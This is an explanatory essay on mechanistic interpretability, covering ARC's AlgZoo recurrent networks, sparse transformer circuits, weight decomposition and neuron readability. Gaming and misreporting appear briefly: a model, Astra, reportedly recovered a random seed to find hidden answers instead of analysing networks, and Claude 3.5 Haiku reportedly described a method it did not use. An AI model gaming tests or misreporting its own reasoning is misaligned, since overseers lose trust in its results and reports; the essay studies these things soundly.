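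In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, challenged other people to explain a one-layer transformer he had trained. It received two numbers from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. Casper had labeled the pairs using a secret rule, and he asked for both the rule and the mechanism by which the network followed it. The correct labels formed bands and curves when plotted on a 113-by-113 grid, and the network got 98.6% of them right.

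Two researchers worked out most of the mechanism in about 24 hours. They found that the network had more or less memorized the shapes in a compressed form, rather than learning a formula for the pattern. It stored two values for each possible first number and two for each possible second number. It added these values in pairs to get two totals, and answered 1 when both were above a threshold. The MLP layer did little more than this final check.

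They tested their explanation with causal scrubbing, swapping activations between inputs in ways the explanation allowed, such as when both totals stayed on the same side of their thresholds. About 94% of the network's answers stayed the same. The explanation is less complete than the one for modular addition. It treats attention as fixed, although fixing it changes about 7% of the network's answers, and it does not explain why the mistakes cluster along the curved edges of the pattern.

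The researchers never found Casper's rule, and argued that nobody could find it by studying the network, because the network had not learned it. They did not consider this a failure, since their aim was to explain what the network does, and I think they were right. A lookup table with a threshold is a readable algorithm, and wherever it disagrees with the true rule, it predicts the network's answers better. But the result will disappoint anyone who hopes to learn new science by reading the algorithms inside trained networks.

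Casper accepted the solution. From it, he concluded that researchers' usual practice of choosing which networks to explain had, he thought, encouraged a belief that networks run neat, hidden programs, when many may instead be filling in the gaps between memorised examples. Modular addition, combining shuffles and the MIPS tasks all follow exact rules. The researchers knew those rules before they looked inside the networks, although they still had to discover which algorithms the networks used.

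## Networks that find the second-largest number

Casper's complaint about hand-picked networks applies less to ARC's AlgZoo, because ARC released most of the networks in it without knowing how they work. The collection has four families of small recurrent networks and transformers, one for each task. ARC has spent by far the longest on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.4, −1.2, 1.7, the answer is the first position, which holds 0.4.

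### One design in three sizes

All the networks in this family are recurrent networks of the simplest kind. Every activation starts at zero, and the final state gives a score to each position:

new state = ReLU(A × old state + B × new number)

scores = C × final state

The position with the highest score is the network's answer. With d neurons and a list of n numbers, B contains d weights, A contains d² and C contains n × d, which makes d × (1 + d + n) in total. ARC described three of these networks in detail:

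| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of random guessing | ARC's view of its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 50% | Complete |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 33% | More or less complete |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 10% | Incomplete |

These accuracies are for lists of independent standard normal numbers. The networks have no biases, so doubling every number in a list doubles all the scores and leaves the answer unchanged. Examples can therefore use whole numbers.

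### Ten parameters

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC found a set of weights that always gets this right. If p and q are the activations of the two neurons and x is the number the network is reading, then

new p = ReLU(−p + q + x)

new q = ReLU(p − q − x)

score for the first position = p − q

score for the second position = q − p.

On the list (3, 1), the state is (3, 0) after the first number, because the ReLU turns −3 into zero. After the second number, p = ReLU(−3 + 0 + 1) = 0 and q = ReLU(3 − 0 − 1) = 2, so the state is (0, 2). The scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

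This works for every list of two numbers, u and v. After the first number, p stores u if u is positive and q stores |u| if u is negative, so p − q equals u. The second number then changes p to ReLU(v − u) and q to ReLU(u − v). Only one of these can be above zero, and it gives the higher score to the position of the smaller number.

Training produced a slightly distorted version of this algorithm. ARC first rescaled the two trained neurons so that their input weights were exactly +1 and −1. Rescaling a neuron changes nothing if its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor as its incoming weights grow. The trained network then has the form

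new p = ReLU(−ap + bq + x)

new q = ReLU(cp − dq − x),

where a and d are between 0 and 1, and b and c are at least 1. In the hand-built version, all four are exactly 1.

Suppose the first number, u, is positive. After the second number, v, p is active if v is greater than au, and q is active if v is less than cu. For example, if a were 0.8, c were 1.3 and u were 1, only q would be active for v below 0.8, only p for v above 1.3, and both in between. A negative first number similarly gives three more cases. The possible lists therefore fall into six regions, each with a single linear formula for the scores.

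In four of the regions, only one neuron is active and the network is always right. The errors come from the other two, where u and v are close and both neurons are active. There, the difference between the scores is a₀u − a₁v, and the network is right about every list only if a₀ and a₁ are equal. ARC found them equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network's answer therefore changes along a line tilted slightly from u = v, and the network is wrong about the lists that fall between the two lines.

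The tilt determines the error rate. In each of the two regions, the lines are about 1/4,096 of a radian apart, so the wrong answers cover about 1/2,048 of a radian in total. For two independent normal numbers, every direction from the origin is equally likely, so the error rate should be about 1/2,048 divided by the 2π radians in a full circle, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

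The explanation also did well on surprise accounting, which adds up in bits everything that had to turn out a particular way. ARC counted about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether a, b, c and d are above or below 1 | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each region with one active neuron | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ match to one part in 2,048 in the other two regions | 22 |

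Four of these bits seem to be redundant. In a region with one active neuron, the ratio of a₀ to a₁ is exactly a, b, c or d, so the second and third checks establish the same facts. The total could therefore be 36. This makes little difference, because the last check accounts for most of the surprise, with 11 bits for each of the two regions.

ARC considers the network fully understood because 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that training put into it. Training probably had to bring a₀ and a₁ close together to make the errors so rare. Nobody has measured that amount directly, so the match is a judgement. But the explanation predicts the error rate almost exactly, and the algorithm is simple enough to follow.

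### Thirty-two parameters

ARC explained the smallest network by checking its regions almost one by one. This is already a poor way to explain a network with four neurons and three numbers, which could have up to 110 regions, compared with six in the smaller network. The first number again gives two cases, depending on its sign. Each of the four neurons can switch on or off at a different value of the second number, which divides each case into as many as five. The third number can divide each of those into as many as 11.

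If each region took ten bits to check, the explanation would contain 1,100 bits of surprise. But 32 weights of 32 bits each can hold only 1,024 bits, so training could not have put that much optimisation into the network. The explanation would be accurate, but it would treat many facts that probably have a common cause as separate coincidences.

ARC looked for that common cause in approximate symmetries, which let one check cover several cases. The hand-built two-neuron network, for example, has an exact symmetry. Changing the signs of both numbers swaps the activations of p and q, which changes the signs of both scores. On (3, 1) the final state is (0, 2), so on (−3, −1) it must be (2, 0), and the network picks the first position. Someone who knows this symmetry needs to check only three of the six regions.

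A trained network has such symmetries only roughly. Using one in an explanation reduces computation and bits of surprise because there are fewer regions to check, but measuring how nearly the symmetry holds adds back some of both. ARC researchers George Robinson and Jacob Hilton worked through the details for the 32-parameter network. Hilton produced two estimates of its accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation.

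These estimates for the 32-parameter network required a much longer analysis and were only roughly as efficient as sampling. On the ten-parameter network, a few operations could replace tens of thousands of runs. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the larger network, though it is less sure than it was about the smaller one.

The analysis again led to a better network, which ARC built by hand with help from Michael Sklar. It is wrong on 0.01% of lists, compared with 1.5% for the trained network. This is good evidence that ARC knows what algorithm the trained network approximates. The estimates are still necessary, because a network that is almost always right can't explain the trained network's mistakes.

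### Keeping track of the largest number

The third network has 16 neurons and takes ten numbers as input. Zihao Chen trained it and did the first analysis. Checking regions is infeasible here, even with symmetries, because there could be more than three million regions after the network has processed only four of the ten numbers. ARC instead looked for neurons whose weights were simple enough to interpret.

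Two neurons, numbers 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the other 14. If n₂ and n₄ are their activations, their weights are close to

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄).

If M is the sum of the two old activations, then the new n₂ is M, because activations are never negative. The new n₄ is ReLU(x − M), which is the amount by which x exceeds M, or zero if it doesn't. The new sum is therefore the larger of M and x. Since the sum starts at zero, it equals the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 stores the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 stores how much the latest number raised it.

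Neurons 6 and 7 depend mainly on these two:

new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x).

ReLU(a − b) equals max(a, b) − b, so neuron 7 stores the largest number so far minus the latest one. Neuron 6 does the same calculation with n₂ alone, which doesn't yet reflect the number before x, so neuron 6 stores the largest of all the numbers except that one, minus the latest. ARC calls this kind of quantity a leave-one-out maximum.

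Neuron 1 combines all four:

new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x).

The old n₇ is M minus the previous number, so n₂ + n₄ − n₇ is the previous number. Adding n₆ gives the leave-one-out maximum from the previous step. Neuron 1 therefore carries that maximum forward and now leaves out the number two places before the latest.

For example, suppose the first six numbers in a list are negative and the last four are 1, 7, 5 and 3. With the idealised weights, the activations after each of the last four numbers are:

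| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Adding the latest number, 3, back to the last three activations in the bottom row gives 7, 7 and 5. These are the overall maximum, the maximum without the 5, and the maximum without the 7. A leave-one-out maximum therefore shows whether the omitted number was the largest and, if it was, what the second-largest is.

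The final activations of these five neurons still don't determine the position of the second-largest number. If the last four numbers were 5, 7, 1 and 3, all five neurons would finish with exactly the same activations, but the second-largest number would be in the seventh position instead of the ninth. The other 11 neurons must somehow provide the missing information.

ARC extended the pattern to build a network by hand that calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima (the largest number left when each entry is removed in turn). The network uses 22 neurons and is right on 99% of lists.

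### Why the explanation stops short

The hand-built network is a readable algorithm for the task, but the trained network uses a different one. The hand-built network has 22 neurons and 726 parameters, and the trained network's 16 neurons are too few to do the same calculation in the same way. ARC has not found which trained neurons, if any, correspond to most of the hand-built ones.

The five readable neurons were easy to interpret because most of their incoming weights are close to zero. Most of the other 11 receive substantial input from many neurons, so nobody can write down their formulas from a few large weights.

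Even the formulas for the five neurons are approximate, and ARC has not worked out how much this matters. Small errors in neurons 2 and 4 affect neurons 6 and 7, and errors in all four affect neuron 1. The network also repeats the calculation at every step, so an error in one step can affect the next. ARC says the approximation error becomes more significant for the more complicated neurons.

One could reasonably claim to have read part of this network's algorithm. ARC objects that this partial reading does not yet predict anything about how often the network is right. Using the hand-built network's 99% accuracy as an estimate would give an error of 3.7 percentage points, and running the network on about 33 random inputs typically gives an equally accurate estimate.

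ARC therefore issued a challenge to find a method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy mechanistically and is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. This limit is tight because the network needs so little computation to run. Processing one list takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a method that uses 2.9 million has to compete with 1,000 runs, whose typical error is only 0.67 percentage points. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough, even though full understanding, as judged by surprise accounting, would be harder to achieve.

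The method should also work on five more networks that ARC trained from different random starting points. ARC expects a solution would have to combine the search for readable neurons with the region-checking it used on the smaller networks, and that a program would have to carry out most of the analysis.

One contestant in ARC's estimation contest trained a model to predict a network's averages directly from its weights. Hilton points out that mechanistic methods would struggle to compete with this shortcut on trained networks, which is one reason ARC based the contest on random ones. Someone could try the shortcut on AlgZoo by training thousands of similar networks, and the trained predictor might be very accurate without explaining any of them.

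### What readers found

Two readers took up the problem in the comments under ARC's post. The first studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found a formula for the input each one receives from the rest of the network:

input ≈ α × (largest number so far) + β × (second-largest so far, or zero if that is negative),

where α and β depend on the neuron and on how long ago the largest number appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these inputs (an R² of 0.992), though only about 95% in some subsets of the data.

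This agrees well with what ARC had read from the weights. A leave-one-out maximum is the largest number so far, or the second-largest if the largest is the one left out. ARC's idealised weights therefore imply the reader's formula for neurons 1, 6 and 7, with α and β always equal to 0 or 1. The fit suggests that neuron 8, which ARC had not explained, belongs to the same group.

The reader called this far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. The explanation only partly showed how the weights produce the pattern, and it did not cover most of the other neurons. It also didn't explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, which the example above doesn't explain either.

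Martin Keane, the second reader, made more progress on position. He found that after an important number arrives, the hidden state follows a spiral as the network reads on, so its angle shows how long ago that number appeared. The output weights turn this angle into scores for the positions.

The network also has to distinguish between two lists in which the largest and second-largest numbers have swapped places. Keane found that the network's final states for the two lists differ by a smaller spiral, about a quarter the size of the main one. This difference raises the score of the second-largest number's position and lowers the score of the largest number's position.

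Keane also tried setting inputs and neurons to zero. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced the accuracy, so no small circuit within the network does the task alone. Setting all but the two largest inputs to zero raised the accuracy to 100%. This is probably the most useful clue so far about the network's mistakes, because it means they come from interference by the other eight inputs.

Hilton asked Keane to turn his account into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. He thought Keane was getting close, but said Keane would have to deduce correlations from the weights instead of just observing them.

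Keane replied with a method for following the two largest numbers through the network. After a large number arrives, the same neurons tend to stay active afterward. If someone knows which neurons are active at each step, they can ignore the ReLUs and combine the remaining steps into one table of weights. Each pair of positions for the two largest numbers needs its own table, so there are 10 × 9 = 90 tables, far fewer than the number of possible regions.

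When the largest number comes first, three patterns in each table account for 94–98% of the variation in the scores. When the second-largest comes first, a single pattern accounts for 87–93%. This suggests that the network uses different dynamics for the two orders, and that each is simple enough for a person to study.

But Keane's calculation includes only the two largest numbers, and the network makes no mistakes when the others are zero. It would therefore estimate the accuracy at 100%, which is 4.7 points too high, about the error expected from an estimate based on 20 random runs. To do better, he would need to calculate how often the other eight numbers change the answer for each of the 90 pairs. Those eight numbers can also change which neurons are active, and then the tables no longer apply. With the same computation as 1,000 runs, he could use only about 32,000 multiplications for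 each pair, enough to multiply two 16-by-16 tables about eight times. Keane wasn't sure he had done quite what Hilton asked.

By mid-2026, Hilton considered the progress in the comments "fairly marginal" and thought researchers were not much closer to meeting the challenge. He could not recall any other work aimed specifically at these networks in the previous six months, not counting ARC's research on other problems that might eventually help. ARC's later posts were about such problems, including random networks and the contest.

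His verdict is fair by the standard of the challenge, since neither reader produced an estimate, but it is a little harsh on what people have learned. ARC had explained how five neurons track the largest numbers but not how the network finds a position, and Keane's spirals are at least a good start on explaining that. Only two people seem to have worked on the problem in public, both in their spare time, so the lack of a solution is only weak evidence that the network cannot be explained.

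### Could AI systems do better?

Nobody appears to have published an AI system's attempt at the AlgZoo challenge. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which AI models analyse the weights of other small networks.

The network's size may not be the main problem. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes an experiment by Liu and Yang in which GPT-6 Astra, without tools, reliably read networks with 353 weights but did worse on networks with 3,457. ARC's network is much closer to the smaller size, and an AI system attempting the challenge could use tools.

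In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave Astra 1,461 problems about small networks. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights, but it could not train anything and could run a network at most 50 times. In one set of problems, a recurrent network of about 20 neurons contained six counters, and Astra had to find exactly how many steps each output took to repeat, which could be more than 10 trillion. It solved all 20 problems without running the network, by reading the counters from the weights and combining them with the Chinese remainder theorem.

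That network is slightly larger than ARC's, but the source of the weights matters more. Astra solved all 478 problems in which a program had written the weights, while 241 of its 243 failures involved trained weights. Most of those failures were on problems that also depended on how a network would treat real photographs or other data that Astra never saw. ARC's challenge does not have this second difficulty, because its lists come from a known distribution. Astra failed only 6% of the time on problems that had trained weights but didn't depend on unseen data.

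This is encouraging, but Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani asked for something different from ARC. They accepted any answer that was good enough and did not require Astra to use less computation than sampling. On ARC's network, even the 50 runs they allowed would give the accuracy to within about three percentage points.

The models are also improving quickly. Astra solved 13 of 30 problems chosen from those where it did worst, and its successor, Astra 6.2, solved 29. An AI system might therefore make progress on the 432-parameter network soon, and a person could then check any formulas it proposed against the weights.

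A correct figure for the network's accuracy would be weak evidence that a system had analysed the network, because the system could have found the figure another way. In early versions of some problems, Astra worked out the seed of the random number generator that had produced a network's initial weights and used it to find the hidden answers, succeeding in 15 of 25 attempts. ARC has published its network's accuracy, so a system could give the right answer without any analysis. Testing a method on copies of the network with noisy weights makes this shortcut much harder, because each copy has a different, unpublished accuracy.

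## What has been read off language models

Each network in AlgZoo does a single task, but a language model does thousands, so researchers usually pick one behaviour and look for the parts of the model that produce it. In the best-known example, from 2022, researchers studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They found a circuit of more than two dozen of its 144 attention heads that does indirect object identification, in which the model has to finish the sentence about John giving away a drink with "Mary". A head is a part of an attention layer that moves its own selection of information between tokens.

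Some of the heads become active when a name appears for the second time. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to the repeated name. Those later heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

The circuit covers one choice in one type of sentence, and it doesn't explain the nearly 200,000 weights inside each head. Four years later, in *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split the model's attention and MLP weights into 442,368 components without using any information about the circuit. One component in an early head responds to repeated names, and it feeds components in the later head that turns attention away from those names. When the researchers removed two components from that later head, most of the relevant attention pattern disappeared. Other components were less specific than the circuit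 seems to require. One responds to any token that follows a name, not specifically to the token that follows "John".

### Training with most weights at zero

Ordinary training spreads a behaviour over many weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this by limiting how many nonzero weights a model could have. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit during training until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream.

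They also wrote 20 simple tests, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each test, an automatic search removed as much of the model as it could until the loss on the test reached 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Each removed part was frozen at its average activation. The remaining parts, called nodes, and the nonzero weights between them, called edges, formed the circuit. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

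The clearest circuit closes strings. In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must end with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit relies on one attention head, which gives each earlier token a key and a value. The closer a token's key matches the query of the current token, the more of its value the head copies. The circuit works as follows:

1. The opening mark enters the residual stream, with separate channels for single and double marks.
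2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head finds the opening mark and copies its type.
4. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

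The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, all of which a person can check, and it is a readable algorithm for this choice. But its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of these. The explanation does not cover what the other 32 do when the model processes other code.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One head gives each open bracket a positive value and averages the values over all the tokens so far. Another head compares the average with a threshold, and the model writes two brackets if the average exceeds it.

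If the model uses this algorithm, it should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues found this error even with the whole model running, and dense models of similar ability made it too. They also caused the opposite error in the first model by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list. These failures are good evidence for the explanation because it predicted them for new inputs.

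### How much of the sparse models this covers

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, spending about a day on each. They were less sure of the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. Even the bracket circuit is more complicated than described. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out 59 other channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

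This method does not look practical for larger models. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues propose building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and hope to find the same circuits in more advanced models.

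They also tried to explain an existing dense model with a sparse one. They trained the two together, with translators between their activations at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's channel that encodes the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with the wrong mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect. This suggests that the two models store some of the same information in corresponding places, but it doesn't show that they use the same algorithm.

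### Circuits the model may not use

A small circuit can perform a task differently from the model it came from. In 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the work with models trained on short, simple stories. The main result mostly held up, since sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked readable. But several checks suggested that the search could produce circuits the model does not use.

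One check of circuit search began with a sensible task, continuing a sentence with "he" after a male name and "she" after a female one, and then changed the right answers to "is" and "when". The model had no reason to have learned this nonsensical rule, but the search still found a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the time. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. A larger circuit is therefore some evidence of a false result, but 30 nodes is still small enough to be mistaken for a real finding.

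Another check used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. Every sentence used in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have been matching the first name. Many of the extracted circuits were readable and accurate on the original sentences but got nearly all of the same-gender sentences wrong, so they would have misled anyone who used them to predict the model's behaviour.

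One cause may be that the effects of removing different parts can cancel out. If one part adds 5 to the score of an answer and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, although the model uses both. A search that tries thousands of combinations will find many such coincidences. Transformers also rescale their activations just before the output, so a few remaining nodes can have a much larger effect than they had in the full model. When the researcher held this rescaling fixed, the circuits became much larger.

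These results are a serious problem for the search but not necessarily for sparse training. The replication used its own models and tasks, and it set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had replaced them with averages. Gao and colleagues had also said that their ablation test was imperfect and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. The bracket circuit is better supported than most because its predictions held in the full model.

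### Describing one weight at a time

Researchers can study what each weight does instead of starting from a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify where the weight matters.

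To test a description of a weight's function, they restored the weight only where the description applied and measured how much of the lost performance came back, as in Christiano's replacement test. A good description should apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight there should recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else should recover at most 25%. One weight in the sparse model from Gao and colleagues passed easily. Restoring it only at the words "import" and "from", where it matters, recovered all of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none.

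| Model | Weights passing on the text used to write the description | Passing on one new sample of text | Passing reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the 2026 replication | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the 2026 replication | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

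The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights sampled from the MLP layers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report a headline figure of 12 to 31% for sparse models, but the figure is about 10 to 15% on the strictest test. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the results by up to 30 percentage points, so the gap between sparse and dense models is more informative than any single figure.

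The true share could be higher, because the functions could use only words and their neighbours. A weight that matters only inside an unfinished string, for example, would probably fail. But a description that passes covers only when a weight matters, not what it does. Knowing that a weight matters at "import" is not enough to tell whether it helps the model predict the name of a module or the end of the line. Even a full set of such descriptions would not be enough to run the network by hand.

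### One prompt at a time

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, works on ordinary production models but explains only one answer at a time. It replaces the model's MLP layers with a transcoder, then graphs how the transcoder's features influenced one another in producing that answer. Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful examples captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

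Gao and colleagues point out that the method does not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. The general connections between features are also very noisy, so researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt to get a clean circuit. Explaining a quarter of the prompts therefore does not amount to explaining a quarter of the model, since a person could study a thousand graphs and still not have rules for the next prompt.

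The rules may be complicated even for arithmetic. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two main paths. One gave a rough estimate of the answer, near 92. The other used the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When someone asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply instead described the school method of carrying the one.

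Researchers studying arithmetic in an open model, Llama 3 8B, had reached a similar view in 2024. They found many neurons that each apply a simple rule of thumb, such as favouring answers within a certain range. No single rule is reliable, but the right answer usually gets the most support overall.

A person can read each of these rules and could in principle write them all down as a complete algorithm. But a long list of overlapping rules is much harder to check than the school method, which a person can learn once and apply to numbers of any length. The rules are some evidence for the view of Nanda's team at Google DeepMind that many messy rules of thumb contribute to a model's performance. They also show that an exact task does not guarantee an exact algorithm, since the language model apparently did not learn one compact method for arithmetic from text, unlike the small networks that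 learned modular addition.

### Splitting the weights into parts

The most direct attempt at a whole language model so far divides its weights into simpler parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Each part reads one pattern from the activations and writes another. If x is the list of activations entering a weight matrix W, then

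Wx ≈ u₁(v₁ · x) + u₂(v₂ · x) + … ,

where v₁ is the pattern that the first part reads and u₁ is the pattern it writes. The product v₁ · x measures how strongly the first pattern is present in x.

A matrix can be split like this in endless ways, so Bushnaq and colleagues looked for simple parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one token. Most importantly, removing the unneeded parts in *any* combination, wholly or partly, should not change the model's output. During training, an adversary searched for the combination that did the most damage. This rules out the cancelling pair described above, because the adversary would remove one part and keep the other.

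Bushnaq and colleagues started with room for 38,912 parts, but the model used only about 10,000. On average, it needed 205 of them per token, or about 2%. The parts generally respond to coherent kinds of text, and many of those in attention layers span several heads. If that is typical, whole heads were too crude a unit for the 2022 circuit. The researchers also used the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts words about emotions.

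With every part in place, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Keeping only the parts marked as needed on each token raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached 8 to 12% of the way through training. One-sentence descriptions of features did far worse in an even smaller part of a model, but here a computer ran the parts themselves, not descriptions of them.

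The adversary could also still break the explanation. After 20 rounds of searching, the model's text remained partly sensible, but after 160 its predictions were unrelated to the original ones. Some weakness is acceptable, because a powerful enough adversary can break even a correct explanation by combining small amounts of noise. But it is unclear how much weakness is too much, and therefore whether these are the parts the model really uses.

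The list of parts is also long. Each part takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers to describe, depending on the matrix, so 10,000 parts take between 15 and 38 million. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues split matrices containing about 28 million weights in total and left out the rest of the model, which converts between tokens and activations. The benefit is that each part has a recognisable role and few are needed at once.

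### Attempts on larger models

Cao and colleagues tested this method on one weight matrix in each of three larger models. They gave a language model five examples of text, four that activated one part and one that activated a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Parts found by the method of Bushnaq and colleagues | Parts found by the method of Cao and colleagues |
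|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

The new method does better because it ties each part to a feature in the model's activations and checks the result at the matrix instead of at the model's final output. Using it to edit one feature in Qwen-3-8B by removing parts was also 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random parts, while the older method did no better than random.

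Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and pass tests in which they are removed in any combination, because these had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. These requirements were meant to ensure that the parts belong to the model. The new parts are easier to read, but it is less certain that they describe what the model does on unfamiliar text. The comparison also covers only one matrix in each model, and its authors designed one of the methods.

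To reduce the number of connections, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix as the product of two matrices that contain many zeros. Each unit between the two reads from a limited number of inputs and writes to a limited number of outputs. They replaced all of GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices with these products. The errors built up from layer to layer and the loss reached 3.90, but further training of the nonzero weights lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached a loss of 3.45 and needed about 140 times as much training text.

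This avoids much of the computation that sparse training requires, one of the main objections to it. However, the replacement still has 26.8 million nonzero weights in its matrices. The extra training may also have changed how it works, so an explanation of the replacement might not apply to the original GPT-2. Yan and colleagues examined six important units in a circuit for comparing numbers. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two responded to grammar or names. They warn against assuming that units are independent or have a single meaning.

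### Reading single neurons

Researchers built these methods because single neurons had seemed unreadable. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". In the small model Anthropic studied, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for readability. A project at OpenAI that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now gives a very different estimate. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis based on preliminary checks, and says the figures depend on how much attention one pays to weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

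Part of the change comes from better tools. One neuron responds to text about the *Titanic* but also to text that seemed unrelated. In many of those cases it was predicting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool could not detect because it used only the preceding text. Shone and Dunlap describe a similar neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on text about a password-cracking program and on text about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, which should make connections between distant layers easier to read.

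Cammarata explains many of the remaining mixtures by how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron makes sense only to someone who knows this history, and a person who had seen only the early examples would not have predicted the last one. For an end-to-end explanation, predicting when a neuron will fire matters more than finding a story that links its uses.

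The claims have met with scepticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Christopher Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right because they measure different things. Someone could recognise nearly every neuron's main function and still understand very little of what the neurons do together.

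Neurons are already useful without that further step. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For changing a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training.

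### Why readable parts are not yet an algorithm

In Olah's comparison of a neural network to a compiled program, a neuron or feature corresponds to a variable. Knowing what every variable stands for helps a great deal, but the algorithm also includes the instructions that determine how each variable changes the others. Researchers have labeled many neurons and features in language models but have worked out very few of the instructions that connect them.

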